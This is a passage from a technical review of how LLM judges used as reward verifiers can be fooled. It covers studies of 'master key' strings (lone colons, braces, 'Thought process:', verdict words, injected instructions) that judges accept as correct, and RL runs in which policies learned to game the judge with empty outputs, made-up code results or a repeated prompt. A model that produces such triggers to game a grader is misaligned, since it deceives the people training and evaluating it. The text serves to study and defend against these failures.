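Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and found that the false-positive rate on master keys rises, falls and rises again as the models grow. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest master keys but was useless as a judge because its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers, corrected for chance, was only 0.10. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters agreed with GPT-4o much more closely but accepted far more master keys. The rate was low again at 7 and 14 billion parameters, then climbed at 32 and 72 billion.

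They conclude that mid-sized judges offer the best balance. Their Llama results don't support this as a general rule, because Llama-3-8B is about as large as the safer Qwen models but accepted 76.9% of the responses.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise among the largest models occurs because a capable judge solves the question itself, compares its own answer with the reference answer, and, when the two match, accepts the output without checking it. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally, and other models less often. They offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents self-solving as the root cause of the problem.

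Their main evidence comes from deleting the question from the judge's prompt, so the judge has nothing to solve. Average false-positive rates changed as follows.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B, with → without the question | Qwen2.5-7B, with → without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% |
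| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% |

The mathematics results fit the hypothesis well. But on NaturalReasoning, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the responses when it had no question to solve, so something else must cause most of its errors there. The smaller judge's rates also fell by a similar or larger proportion on most of the sets, although the hypothesis is meant to explain how large judges differ.

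Zhao and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for a defence, and it may be better evidence. They asked four judges to reason step by step before the verdict, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. If judges solve the questions themselves, writing out their reasoning should help them do so. False positives should then be most common on easy questions and with more capable judges. The table compares the average false positive rates without and with reasoning. The last two AIME figures with reasoning are averages calculated from the paper's results for each master key.

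| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

With reasoning, every judge accepted responses most often on the easiest set and least often on the hardest, and the larger judge in each family accepted more than the smaller one on all three sets. This is what we would expect if the judges were solving the problems themselves. Without reasoning, the pattern is much less consistent. Both Llama judges accepted more on AIME than on GSM8K, so something else probably led them to accept the responses. The prompt layout may be responsible, because it puts the reference answer directly below the output, which makes "Solution" followed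 by the correct answer look like a finished solution.

Two tests could separate these explanations. The first is to have each judge answer the questions itself and check whether it accepts master keys mainly on the questions it gets right. The second is to replace the reference answer with a wrong one. A judge that compares its own answer with the reference should find a mismatch and reject the master key, while a judge that reads the reference as part of the output should still accept it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which studies judging errors caused by what a judge already knows, sets the standard that the verdict should depend on the reference answer supplied.

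In the reasoning experiment, step-by-step reasoning and majority votes took several times as much computation and raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. They helped in other cases. For example, they cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on Multi-subject RLVR from 51.4% to 5.3%. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect for each judge and kind of question.

### Training a judge to reject openings

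Zhao and colleagues propose fixing the judge by training it on many openings labelled as wrong. They started with 160,000 training examples released by Su and colleagues, each containing a question, a reference answer, a model's output and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it incorrect. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples and called the result Master-RM.

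| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| After training on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| After training on all 180,000 (Master-RM) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A 32-billion-parameter version reached an average of 0.8% and a maximum of 5.4%.

Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, on which Su and colleagues had already trained the judge in the second row. The verdicts in those examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that accepted "Thought Process:" in the failed run. But the outputs were presumably real attempts at the questions, which that model grades well, so its tendency to accept empty openings would seldom have affected the verdicts.

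The added sentences helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the rate for "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0% and for the blank space from 11.5% to 0.1%. None of the ten master keys was in the training data, and blank spaces and punctuation look nothing like an English sentence, so the improvement on them is generalisation.

Several of the added opening sentences also restate the question. One, for a question about students' donations, states only that the solver has to find the mode, the median and the average. Training on such sentences may therefore also teach the judge to reject outputs that paraphrase the prompt. The ten master keys can't show whether it does, because none of them mentions the question. Labelling the added sentences as wrong also carries a small risk of teaching the judge to reject correct outputs, because the first sentence of a solution to a very easy question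 may already give the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the repair narrowly, trying the six similar phrases on GPT-4o but not on Master-RM. Li and colleagues later ran a harder test with short strings, found by searching for likely continuations that change a judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". Master-RM accepted at least one of these strings on 9.6% of MATH questions and 8.9% of GSM8K questions, compared with 10.8% and 9.2% for the judge trained without the 20,000 extra sentences. So the extra sentences greatly reduced errors on the ten master keys but made little difference on these strings. Both judges were still far more robust than the general-purpose ones, and neither accepted any wrong solution to which Li and colleagues had added the strings.

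#### What agreement with GPT-4o can show

To check that Master-RM did not reject too many answers, Zhao and colleagues had several judges grade 2,500 ordinary answers and compared the verdicts with GPT-4o's. Master-RM's chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o was 0.91.

GPT-4o accepted master keys 14.6% of the time, so agreement with it can't be evidence of robustness. If the 2,500 answers had included master keys, a perfect judge would have lost points for rejecting those that GPT-4o accepted. The comparison is still useful for ordinary answers, because GPT-4o agreed well with five of the researchers, who labelled a subset of 500 answers (0.90). Master-RM also scored 0.90 on that subset, which suggests that it had not become too strict.

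Agreement with people on the same subset reveals little about how a judge handles empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88, almost as high as Master-RM, yet accepted two thirds of the master keys. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement score could easily choose one that rewards a response containing only a colon.

### Training runs that collapsed onto empty outputs

Zhao and colleagues describe one collapsed run, so their paper doesn't show how often a policy finds such a response. Li and colleagues repeated a training run with ten random seeds. They used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B judging its outputs. They gave the policy no master keys or other examples of accepted errors.

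Gupta and Joshi counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs. Five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K met this definition. The threshold is fairly low, at 2.5% of the 8,000 outputs each run produced. But in five of the MATH runs, the average output also shrank to under 30 words by the end, as would be expected if the policy had stopped solving problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the collapsed runs had settled on these outputs by about step 170 of 500.

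The judge accepted 13,190 wrong outputs across both question sets, and 88% of them contained no text. Most of the others that Li and colleagues describe imitated chat formatting, for example by repeating "Assistant" or writing variations of "You are a helpful assistant".

An empty output is probably easy to reinforce because its only token is the one that ends the text, so the whole GRPO update trains the policy to stop immediately. It also works on any prompt. The runs used groups of four, where a single accepted output has an advantage of +1.73.

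The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a run collapsed depended partly on chance. If half of all runs collapse, three runs will all avoid collapse 12.5% of the time, so a few successful runs are weak evidence that a judge is safe.

Li and colleagues then trained the judge to reject the strings from their search and repeated the experiment.

| MATH, ten runs each | Original judge | Retrained judge |
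|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted per run, on average | 655 | 42 |
| Runs with at least 200 accepted errors | 5 | 0 |
| Runs that ended with very short outputs | 5 | 2 |
| Correct outputs | 15.4% | 19.0% |

Across both question sets, accepted empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74. The accuracy figures are rough because the researchers counted any output containing the reference answer or a matching number as correct, which produces its own false positives. Two of the runs with the retrained judge still ended with very short outputs, so rejecting the errors did not always keep the policy writing full solutions.

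A stronger policy exploited the original judge less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong outputs, all below the threshold. This policy could solve more of the problems, so training had more correct outputs to reinforce.

However, all five runs with General-Verifier as the judge collapsed, even though it had rejected nearly all the master keys in the same paper. The policy learned to write solutions that stopped before the answer, and General-Verifier made up an answer and accepted it. This resembles self-solving, in which the judge also supplies what the output lacks. Testing with the ten master keys would not have revealed this error, because unfinished solutions contain real mathematics and the master keys do not.

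### Rules that run before the judge

An empty output is never a correct answer, so a developer can use a rule to reject it before it reaches the judge. This check takes almost no compute and would have removed 88% of the false positives in the runs by Li and colleagues, though the policy might then have learned to use another trigger.

Blocking suspicious strings is less effective. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained an unusual symbol, chat marker, verdict word or reference to the answer. The remaining strings still fooled Qwen3-30B on 94.5% of questions, down from 98.3%. Even "Okay," alone fooled it on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the set. But the same filter cut the rate for Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%, because that judge mostly reacted to chat markers.

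Deleting the question from the judge's prompt is also easy, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics. For general questions, the judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Even for mathematics, deleting the question doesn't always work. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" at most 12.1% of the time without the question. Lyu and colleagues used a different prompt, also without the question, and the same model accepted the phrase on 86% of their problems.

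Requiring a marked final answer would block all ten master keys and the unfinished solutions, but it would also reject correct answers that lack the marker. The policy could still put a brace or the word "Solution" inside the marker, and the judge would then receive the same empty content. If the reference answer is a number, the rule can also require a number inside the marker. If the answer is in words, no simple rule can separate a short correct answer from a short meaningless one, so the judge must still decide.

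## Thirteen patterns tried on verifiers of mathematical answers

Developers tolerate judges that can accept a colon as a correct answer because rule-based checkers reject so many answers that are correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured both problems for mathematics. They compared the accuracy of rules and judges, trained policies with each, and tried 13 patterns of worthless answer on the judges. A later revision added larger judges and one more training run.

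### The correct answers that rules miss

Precision and recall applied to words earlier, but here they apply to whole outputs. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. A recall of 0.78 therefore means a false-negative rate of 22%.

Huang and colleagues had language models answer 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 answers, and its labels closely matched two people's labels on a sample of 200. The table gives the recall of three widely used checkers on answers by a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

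| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| math-verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Precision was 0.99 or higher in every case. The rules did worst on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder sets. One of the correct answers they rejected was 45° where the reference answer was π/4. These match if the question asks for an angle, but a rule can't determine that from the two answers alone.

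Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Math-verify's recall averaged about 0.92 on the two reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that only strong models solve the questions with complicated answers, which are also the hardest to match by rule. If so, a rule-based reward becomes less accurate as the policy improves.

The high precision partly reflects how many of the answers were correct, which depends on who wrote them. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a checker has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.99. It accepts about 62 correct answers and 0.6 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 2%. If only five of the 100 were correct, a checker with the same recall and false-positive rate would accept about 4.4 correct answers and 1.9 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to about 0.70. A policy starting training on hard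 questions is closer to this second case.

### Rules first, then a judge

A hybrid verifier is meant to combine the precision of rules with the recall of a judge. The rules grade every output first, and the judge grades only the outputs they reject. This also saves computation, because the judge doesn't grade the easy correct answers.

Huang and colleagues combined math-verify with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which raised average recall from 0.93 to 0.96. The paper reports precision above 98% for its hybrids. This hybrid reached that level on three of the sets, but on Skywork-OR1 its precision was 95.4%, compared with 98.8% for the rules alone.

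In a hybrid, as in the two-step procedure in the Skywork report, the judge can accept answers that the rules rejected but can't reject answers that the rules accepted. A hybrid also doesn't protect against nonsense. A lone brace or a random string doesn't match the reference answer, so the rules reject it and pass it to the judge, whose decision determines the reward. A developer could have the rules reject some outputs without passing them to the judge, such as those whose extracted answer contains no letter or digit. That would stop the brace but not a random string, which contains both.

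The hybrid did help in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR questions, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.1% with rules alone and 58.3% with the hybrid. When GPT-4o, rather than rules, graded the benchmark answers, the scores were 58.4% and 60.4%, so the advantage shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0.

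### A more accurate judge that failed in training

The small judge often reasoned at length about simple comparisons, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it to be more concise. They had it grade answers to 1,000 questions several times and kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, which left about 20,000 training examples. Fine-tuning improved the judge by the usual measures. On answers that math-verify had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

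They then repeated the training run with the fine-tuned judge. At each saved checkpoint, they sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade them, which gave an "oracle" reward to compare with the training reward. The two stayed close until about iteration 450, when the training reward rose sharply but the oracle reward did not. Benchmark accuracy fell and the run collapsed. The runs with the original judge and with rules alone had no such gap.

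The policy had learned to earn the reward by writing either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters.

The judge's written reasoning shows why it accepted the brace. In one case, the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 and the reference answer was 0.3. The judge misread the brace as the set {0.3}, treated a one-element set as equivalent to its element, and accepted the answer. It had filled in the missing answer, as General-Verifier did with unfinished solutions. In a second case, the reference was 2039191 and the answer was a random string. The judge copied the string into its reasoning and classified the two as mathematically equivalent.

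A summary of the results could easily have hidden this failure, because the best checkpoint of the collapsed run scored 58.1% on the benchmarks, almost the same as the 58.3% from the run with the original judge. A developer who stopped at iteration 400 would have seen a more accurate judge and a normal reward curve.

The fine-tuning data may explain why the judge's better accuracy didn't protect it from these patterns. All the answers in the data came from a capable 32-billion-parameter model, so they presumably were real attempts and included few lone symbols or random strings. The prompt also changed. In the accuracy tests, the original judge's prompt contained only the reference answer and the extracted answer, with an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned judge's prompt added the question but had no such instruction. The study didn't test the fine-tuning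 and the prompt change separately, so some of the new weakness could come from the prompt.

### The probe

To see how common these errors were, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 patterns of answer and tried them on 471 questions from DeepScaleR. Most patterns had several versions, and each question received one version at random. Every judge therefore graded 6,123 wrong answers. The patterns fall into five groups:

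- Answers without content: a single symbol, or 1,000 random characters.
- Verdict words: "Correct" or "Yes" alone, or one such word repeated 20 times.
- Unsupported assertions that the answer is correct, which appeal to the writer's expertise or to an unspecified check.
- Verdicts in an unusual form, such as web page code, mathematical typesetting, look-alike letters or another language.
- Text that gives the judge instructions or imitates part of its prompt (three of the 13 patterns).

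The table shows how often judges accepted four of the patterns, and their average acceptance rate over all 13. The assertions are statements claiming that a check was done, such as "I verified this by checking step by step".

| Judge | Single symbols | Random characters | Repeated verdict words | Assertions | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
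| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 16.1% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 29.5% | 10.6% | 5.5% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| The same judge before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 8.5% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 0.4% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
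| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The Qwen2.5-Math models, which Qwen specialised for mathematics, accepted far more of these answers than general models of the same size. Even at 72 billion parameters, the specialised model accepted 12.0% on average, compared with 1.2% for the general model. The specialised models may be worse at following the grading instruction, but the study didn't test this.

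Verifiers that were more accurate on ordinary answers were not always harder to fool, either. General-Verifier was the most accurate on the answers that math-verify had rejected, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86, compared with 0.79 and 0.62 for the smallest xVerify model. Yet General-Verifier accepted 18.1% of the random strings, while xVerify accepted almost none.

As with the master keys, an average can hide a serious error. Most of the 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B comes from one of the instruction patterns, which it accepted 10% of the time. The average for a single pattern can hide an error too. The single symbols included a comma, a hyphen and both braces, so a judge that always accepted the opening brace and never any other symbol would score at most about 20%, yet a policy could exploit it with the brace alone. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge that accepted the opening brace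 on most problems.

The probe did not predict which judge a policy would exploit. Fine-tuning raised the small judge's average from 12.3% to 18.8%, which is consistent with the collapse, but it halved the rate for random characters. Yet the policy learned to write random characters for the fine-tuned judge and not for the original. Whether a policy exploits a weak judge depends on the policy as well as the judge, so a low rate in a probe is at best partial evidence of safety, and a high rate doesn't mean that training will fail.

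### Judges that reason and judges that only give a verdict

The two xVerify models resisted every pattern, with rates of at most 1.1%. They are discriminative judges, while the others in the table are generative. Huang and colleagues conclude that generative judges tend to be more vulnerable.

Their main explanation is that a misleading answer can disrupt the reasoning a judge writes out. A judge that has started to write about a claimed check may go on as if the check had happened. This is consistent with assertions of correctness being the most successful pattern against the two smaller Qwen2.5-Math models and General-Verifier. The misread brace also fits, because the judge made its mistake early in its reasoning and the rest followed from it.

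They also offer a broader explanation, that a flexible verifier makes the training environment more complex and therefore less robust. This helps explain why judges are easier to fool than rules, but it does little to explain the difference between two kinds of judge, since xVerify is flexible too.

Reasoning can evidently go wrong, but some of the results don't fit the idea that reasoning itself is the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, a generative judge that reasons, accepted none of the assertions in the table. Qwen2.5-14B also accepted none, while Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6%.

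The training data is another possible cause. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained their judges on 43,204 examples, taken from 15 language models' answers to questions from 17 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and any answer whose two labels differed. The researchers also rewrote final answers in more than 1,000 ways, by rephrasing the sentence, wrapping the answer in symbols or inserting separators. This variety may have trained the models to find the answer itself and ignore the text around it. The fine-tuned judge that failed was trained on answers to only 1,000 questions.

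Chen and colleagues trained 14 xVerify models from five families of base model, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The probe covered only two of them, and all 14 learned from the same dataset, so the results are a narrow test of discriminative judges. Testing the other 12 would show whether the base model matters, but not whether the resistance comes from the data or from leaving out the reasoning.

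Zhao and colleagues tested a judge that Su and colleagues had trained on 160,000 examples. Like xVerify, it gives only a yes-or-no verdict, but its training data was different. It accepted master keys at most 0.3% of the time on the three mathematical sets but did worse on general questions, so a discriminative judge can still make these errors outside mathematics.

Leaving out the reasoning is not enough to protect a judge that hasn't been trained for grading. In the main tests by Zhao and colleagues, the general-purpose judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two thirds of the master keys. The results show only that two families of judge were very hard to fool with meaningless answers to mathematical questions after each was trained on tens of thousands of graded answers to give just a verdict. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would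 have to train two judges from the same base model on the same graded answers, one with reasoning and one without.

#### The training run with xVerify

In the revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia and again compared the training reward with GPT-4o's.

| Iteration | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 |
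| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 |

The gap stayed below 0.004 at every checkpoint, including those after the point where the fine-tuned judge had failed. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose from 6.9% to 21.7%.

The gap can be small even if the judge made many errors. With rewards of 0 and 1, and GPT-4o's verdicts taken as the truth, the gap equals the share of outputs wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. If xVerify wrongly accepted 2.3% of the outputs and wrongly rejected 2%, the gap would be only 0.003. The figures do rule out a large surge in false positives like the earlier one, unless GPT-4o accepted the same wrong outputs. But this was a single run, and the earlier collapse came only after hundreds of normal iterations, so xVerify might still fail in a longer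 run or against a different policy.

### Two very different results for Qwen2.5-72B

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the answers in this probe but 66.8% of the master keys in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A developer who read only one of the papers would think the model was among the safest judges available or among the worst, depending on the paper.

The choice of patterns can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues didn't test openings such as "Thought process:", but both studies tested a comma. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted the comma on 77.3% of MATH questions and 86.6% of GSM8K questions. In Huang and colleagues' study, the same model accepted 0.4% of all single symbols, or about two of 471. Even if both were commas, it would have accepted only 2% or 3% of the commas.

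The questions are also an unlikely cause. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate was above 50% on all five sets that Zhao and colleagues used, which ranged from school arithmetic to competition problems. DeepScaleR's questions would have to be very different from those in any of these sets to bring the rate down to 1.2%.

Unlike the judges in the main tests by Zhao and colleagues, those in the probe typically reasoned before giving a verdict. But when Zhao and colleagues added reasoning and a majority vote, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted most master keys on MATH and GSM8K. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't produce a low acceptance rate when the judge can see the question.

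The two studies differ in whether the judge sees the question, and this is the only difference with a measured effect of the right size to explain the gap in their results. Zhao and colleagues included the question in their standard prompt. Huang and colleagues describe a prompt without the question for judges not trained for verification, such as Qwen2.5-72B. The table compares the two studies' averages on the three mathematical sets, calculated from the published rates for each set.

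| Judge | Zhao and colleagues, with the question | Zhao and colleagues, without the question | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 2.3% | 3.7% |

When the prompt omits the question, the two studies get nearly the same results, although they use different patterns and problems. In both, the larger judge then accepts fewer wrong answers than the smaller one. When the prompt includes the question, the larger judge accepts far more wrong answers than the smaller one.

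We can't draw a firm conclusion because it is unclear whether the judge saw the problem during the probe. Huang and colleagues describe the prompt without the question in connection with their accuracy tests. For the probe, they write that they paired each false answer with the original problem and the reference answer, which could mean that the judge saw the problem or only that they stored the three together. If the judge did see it, the main explanation fails.

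Other differences in the prompts might also contribute, but neither paper tested them. The prompt by Huang and colleagues includes a random string as an example of an answer to reject. The one by Zhao and colleagues has a more general instruction to reject bad solutions. A lone comma fits both descriptions, so the difference in wording would have to have a large effect to explain the gap.

The prompts also present the policy's text differently. Huang and colleagues label it as an "Extracted Answer" to compare with the reference, while Zhao and colleagues give the judge a whole response to assess. A comma is obviously not a number when the prompt presents it as an answer. When the prompt asks about a solution, the judge may mistake the reference answer below the comma for the policy's result, and it may do the same with "Solution". This is conjecture, though it would fit the high rate that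 Lyu and colleagues found for "Thought process:" under another prompt without the question.

Testing four versions of one prompt would settle most of this. The versions would cover every combination of including or omitting the question and including or omitting the instruction about nonsense. Running all four on Qwen2.5-72B with the same commas and the same 471 problems would take fewer than 2,000 short verdicts.

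## Which accepted errors a policy learns to produce

A probe shows that a verifier accepts a wrong output written by a tester, but training can reinforce that output only if the policy writes it too. For example, the small judge that Huang and colleagues used before fine-tuning accepted 20.8% of random strings, but the policy trained with it did not learn to write them.

### Three conditions for exploitation

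A false positive is likely to matter in training when three conditions hold:

- The policy sometimes produces the trigger.
- The verifier accepts the trigger reliably.
- Producing the trigger earns more than attempting the question.

The number of outputs in a run affects the first condition. Suppose training samples 8,192 outputs per step, such as 64 for each of 128 prompts, and the policy produces the trigger once in 100,000 outputs. The trigger then appears about once every 12 steps, but a tester who samples 5,000 outputs from the untrained policy has only a 5% chance of seeing it. Training can therefore reinforce a trigger that a test would probably miss.

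A little algebra connects the other two conditions. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output containing the trigger, a the policy's accuracy on ordinary attempts, and b its accuracy when it uses the trigger. If the verifier makes no other errors, an ordinary attempt earns a on average and an output with the trigger earns b + (1 − b)p. The trigger pays when

b + (1 − b)p > a.

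An empty output never contains a correct answer, so b is 0 and the trigger raises the average reward only if p > a. If the verifier accepts empty outputs half the time, the trigger raises the reward only while the policy gets fewer than half of the questions right. An opening word may leave accuracy unchanged, so that b = a. It then raises the average reward for any p above zero, as long as some answers are wrong. Here a, b and p are averages over all prompts, but GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt, so a trigger can raise the reward on hard prompts and lower it on easy ones.

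### Two words with different effects

Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that always judged decimal sums correctly, then added one error per run. In two runs, the verifier accepted every output that contained a chosen word. They trained each policy for 500 steps, with 256 outputs per step, and tested it on 500 new sums.

| Verifier's error | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
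|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong outputs | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the Qwen model scored 20.6% or 53.3%, depending on how randomly it sampled. Training with "Certainly" therefore still improved it, but training with "python" destroyed an ability it already had.

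Including either "Certainly!" or "python" in an output always earned the reward, but the two words affected the rest of the output differently. The policy put "Certainly!" at the start and then solved the sum as before. Learning stalled once nearly every output contained the word, because equal rewards produce no update. To include "python", the policy wrote code for the sum and then made up the result of running it. For example, it reported −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

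The "python" error did not harm a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training. The same verifier bug ruined another policy, so no one could have predicted the difference by testing the verifier alone.

Egashira and colleagues also made the bug trigger less often. When the verifier accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and training was almost normal. This result applies only to "python". With "Certainly" and the numeric tolerance, the harm shrank gradually as the acceptance rate fell.

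Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the word's low "conditional advantage", a measure of how often outputs with a trigger are truly correct. But that measure doesn't depend on how often the verifier accepts the word, so it can't explain why halving the acceptance rate made a difference. A simpler explanation follows from the inequality. Code with an invented result is almost never correct, so at p = 0.5 it no longer earns more reward than ordinary attempts once those succeed half the time.

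### Why some triggers fade

Egashira and colleagues calculate conditional advantage by giving each output the advantage it would have with a perfect verifier, then averaging those advantages over the outputs that contain the trigger. If four of eight outputs are correct, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. A trigger that appears in three of the correct outputs and one of the wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5.

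They trained about 60 policies, each with a verifier that accepted a different three-token phrase. The untrained model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its outputs. The table shows four of these runs.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
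| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage occur naturally in correct solutions, so the policy kept solving sums but stopped improving early. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. So a policy can learn to paste its prompt if the verifier rewards doing so.

"Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but the policy stopped using it and learned to solve the sums. This is surprising because the verifier accepted every output containing the phrase.

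A result by Moya and colleagues suggests an explanation. They treat training as a smooth climb in expected reward and ask when the share q of accepted outputs that are wrong will grow. They divide outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The share of accepted errors grows when

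(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is negative if learning to write correct outputs instead of rejected ones also favours correct outputs over accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same. When the first term is negative, an accepted error can therefore fade while it is rare but grow once it is common. This fits the "let me verify" and "reason step by" runs, though nobody has calculated the terms for either.

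Even "let me verify" was not very rare, since it appeared in about 15 of the 256 outputs in the first step. A trigger that the policy produced once in 100,000 outputs would appear only about once in a 500-step run with 256 outputs per step.

### Hidden keywords and task difficulty

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments with rarer triggers. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded one word per run, which the prompt did not mention. Each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128. Prime Intellect sells training infrastructure, and the post promotes a programme that runs on its platform, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that such experiments are cheap and useful.

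| Hidden word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no trigger is too rare to exploit as long as its probability isn't zero. The runs support this only down to about 0.16%, and that figure is uncertain because all six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so the company may have seen "Tuesday" only once in 640 outputs. If the batch size counts outputs, a whole run sampled 12,800 of them, and a trigger with a frequency of one in 100,000 would have only a 12% chance of appearing. The stories also had no other constraints, so little competed with the hidden word.

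In other runs, the prompts set constraints that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward combined the score on these checks with a hidden bonus for the word "silver".

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the outputs contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
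| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. GRPO's advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, shows why this could happen. If all eight outputs in a group score 0 on the visible task and one earns a bonus of 0.1, that output gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the bonus had been 1. But if four outputs score 0.9, four score 0.3, and one of the weaker four earns the bonus, that output's advantage is −0.73, so the update makes it less likely despite the bonus.

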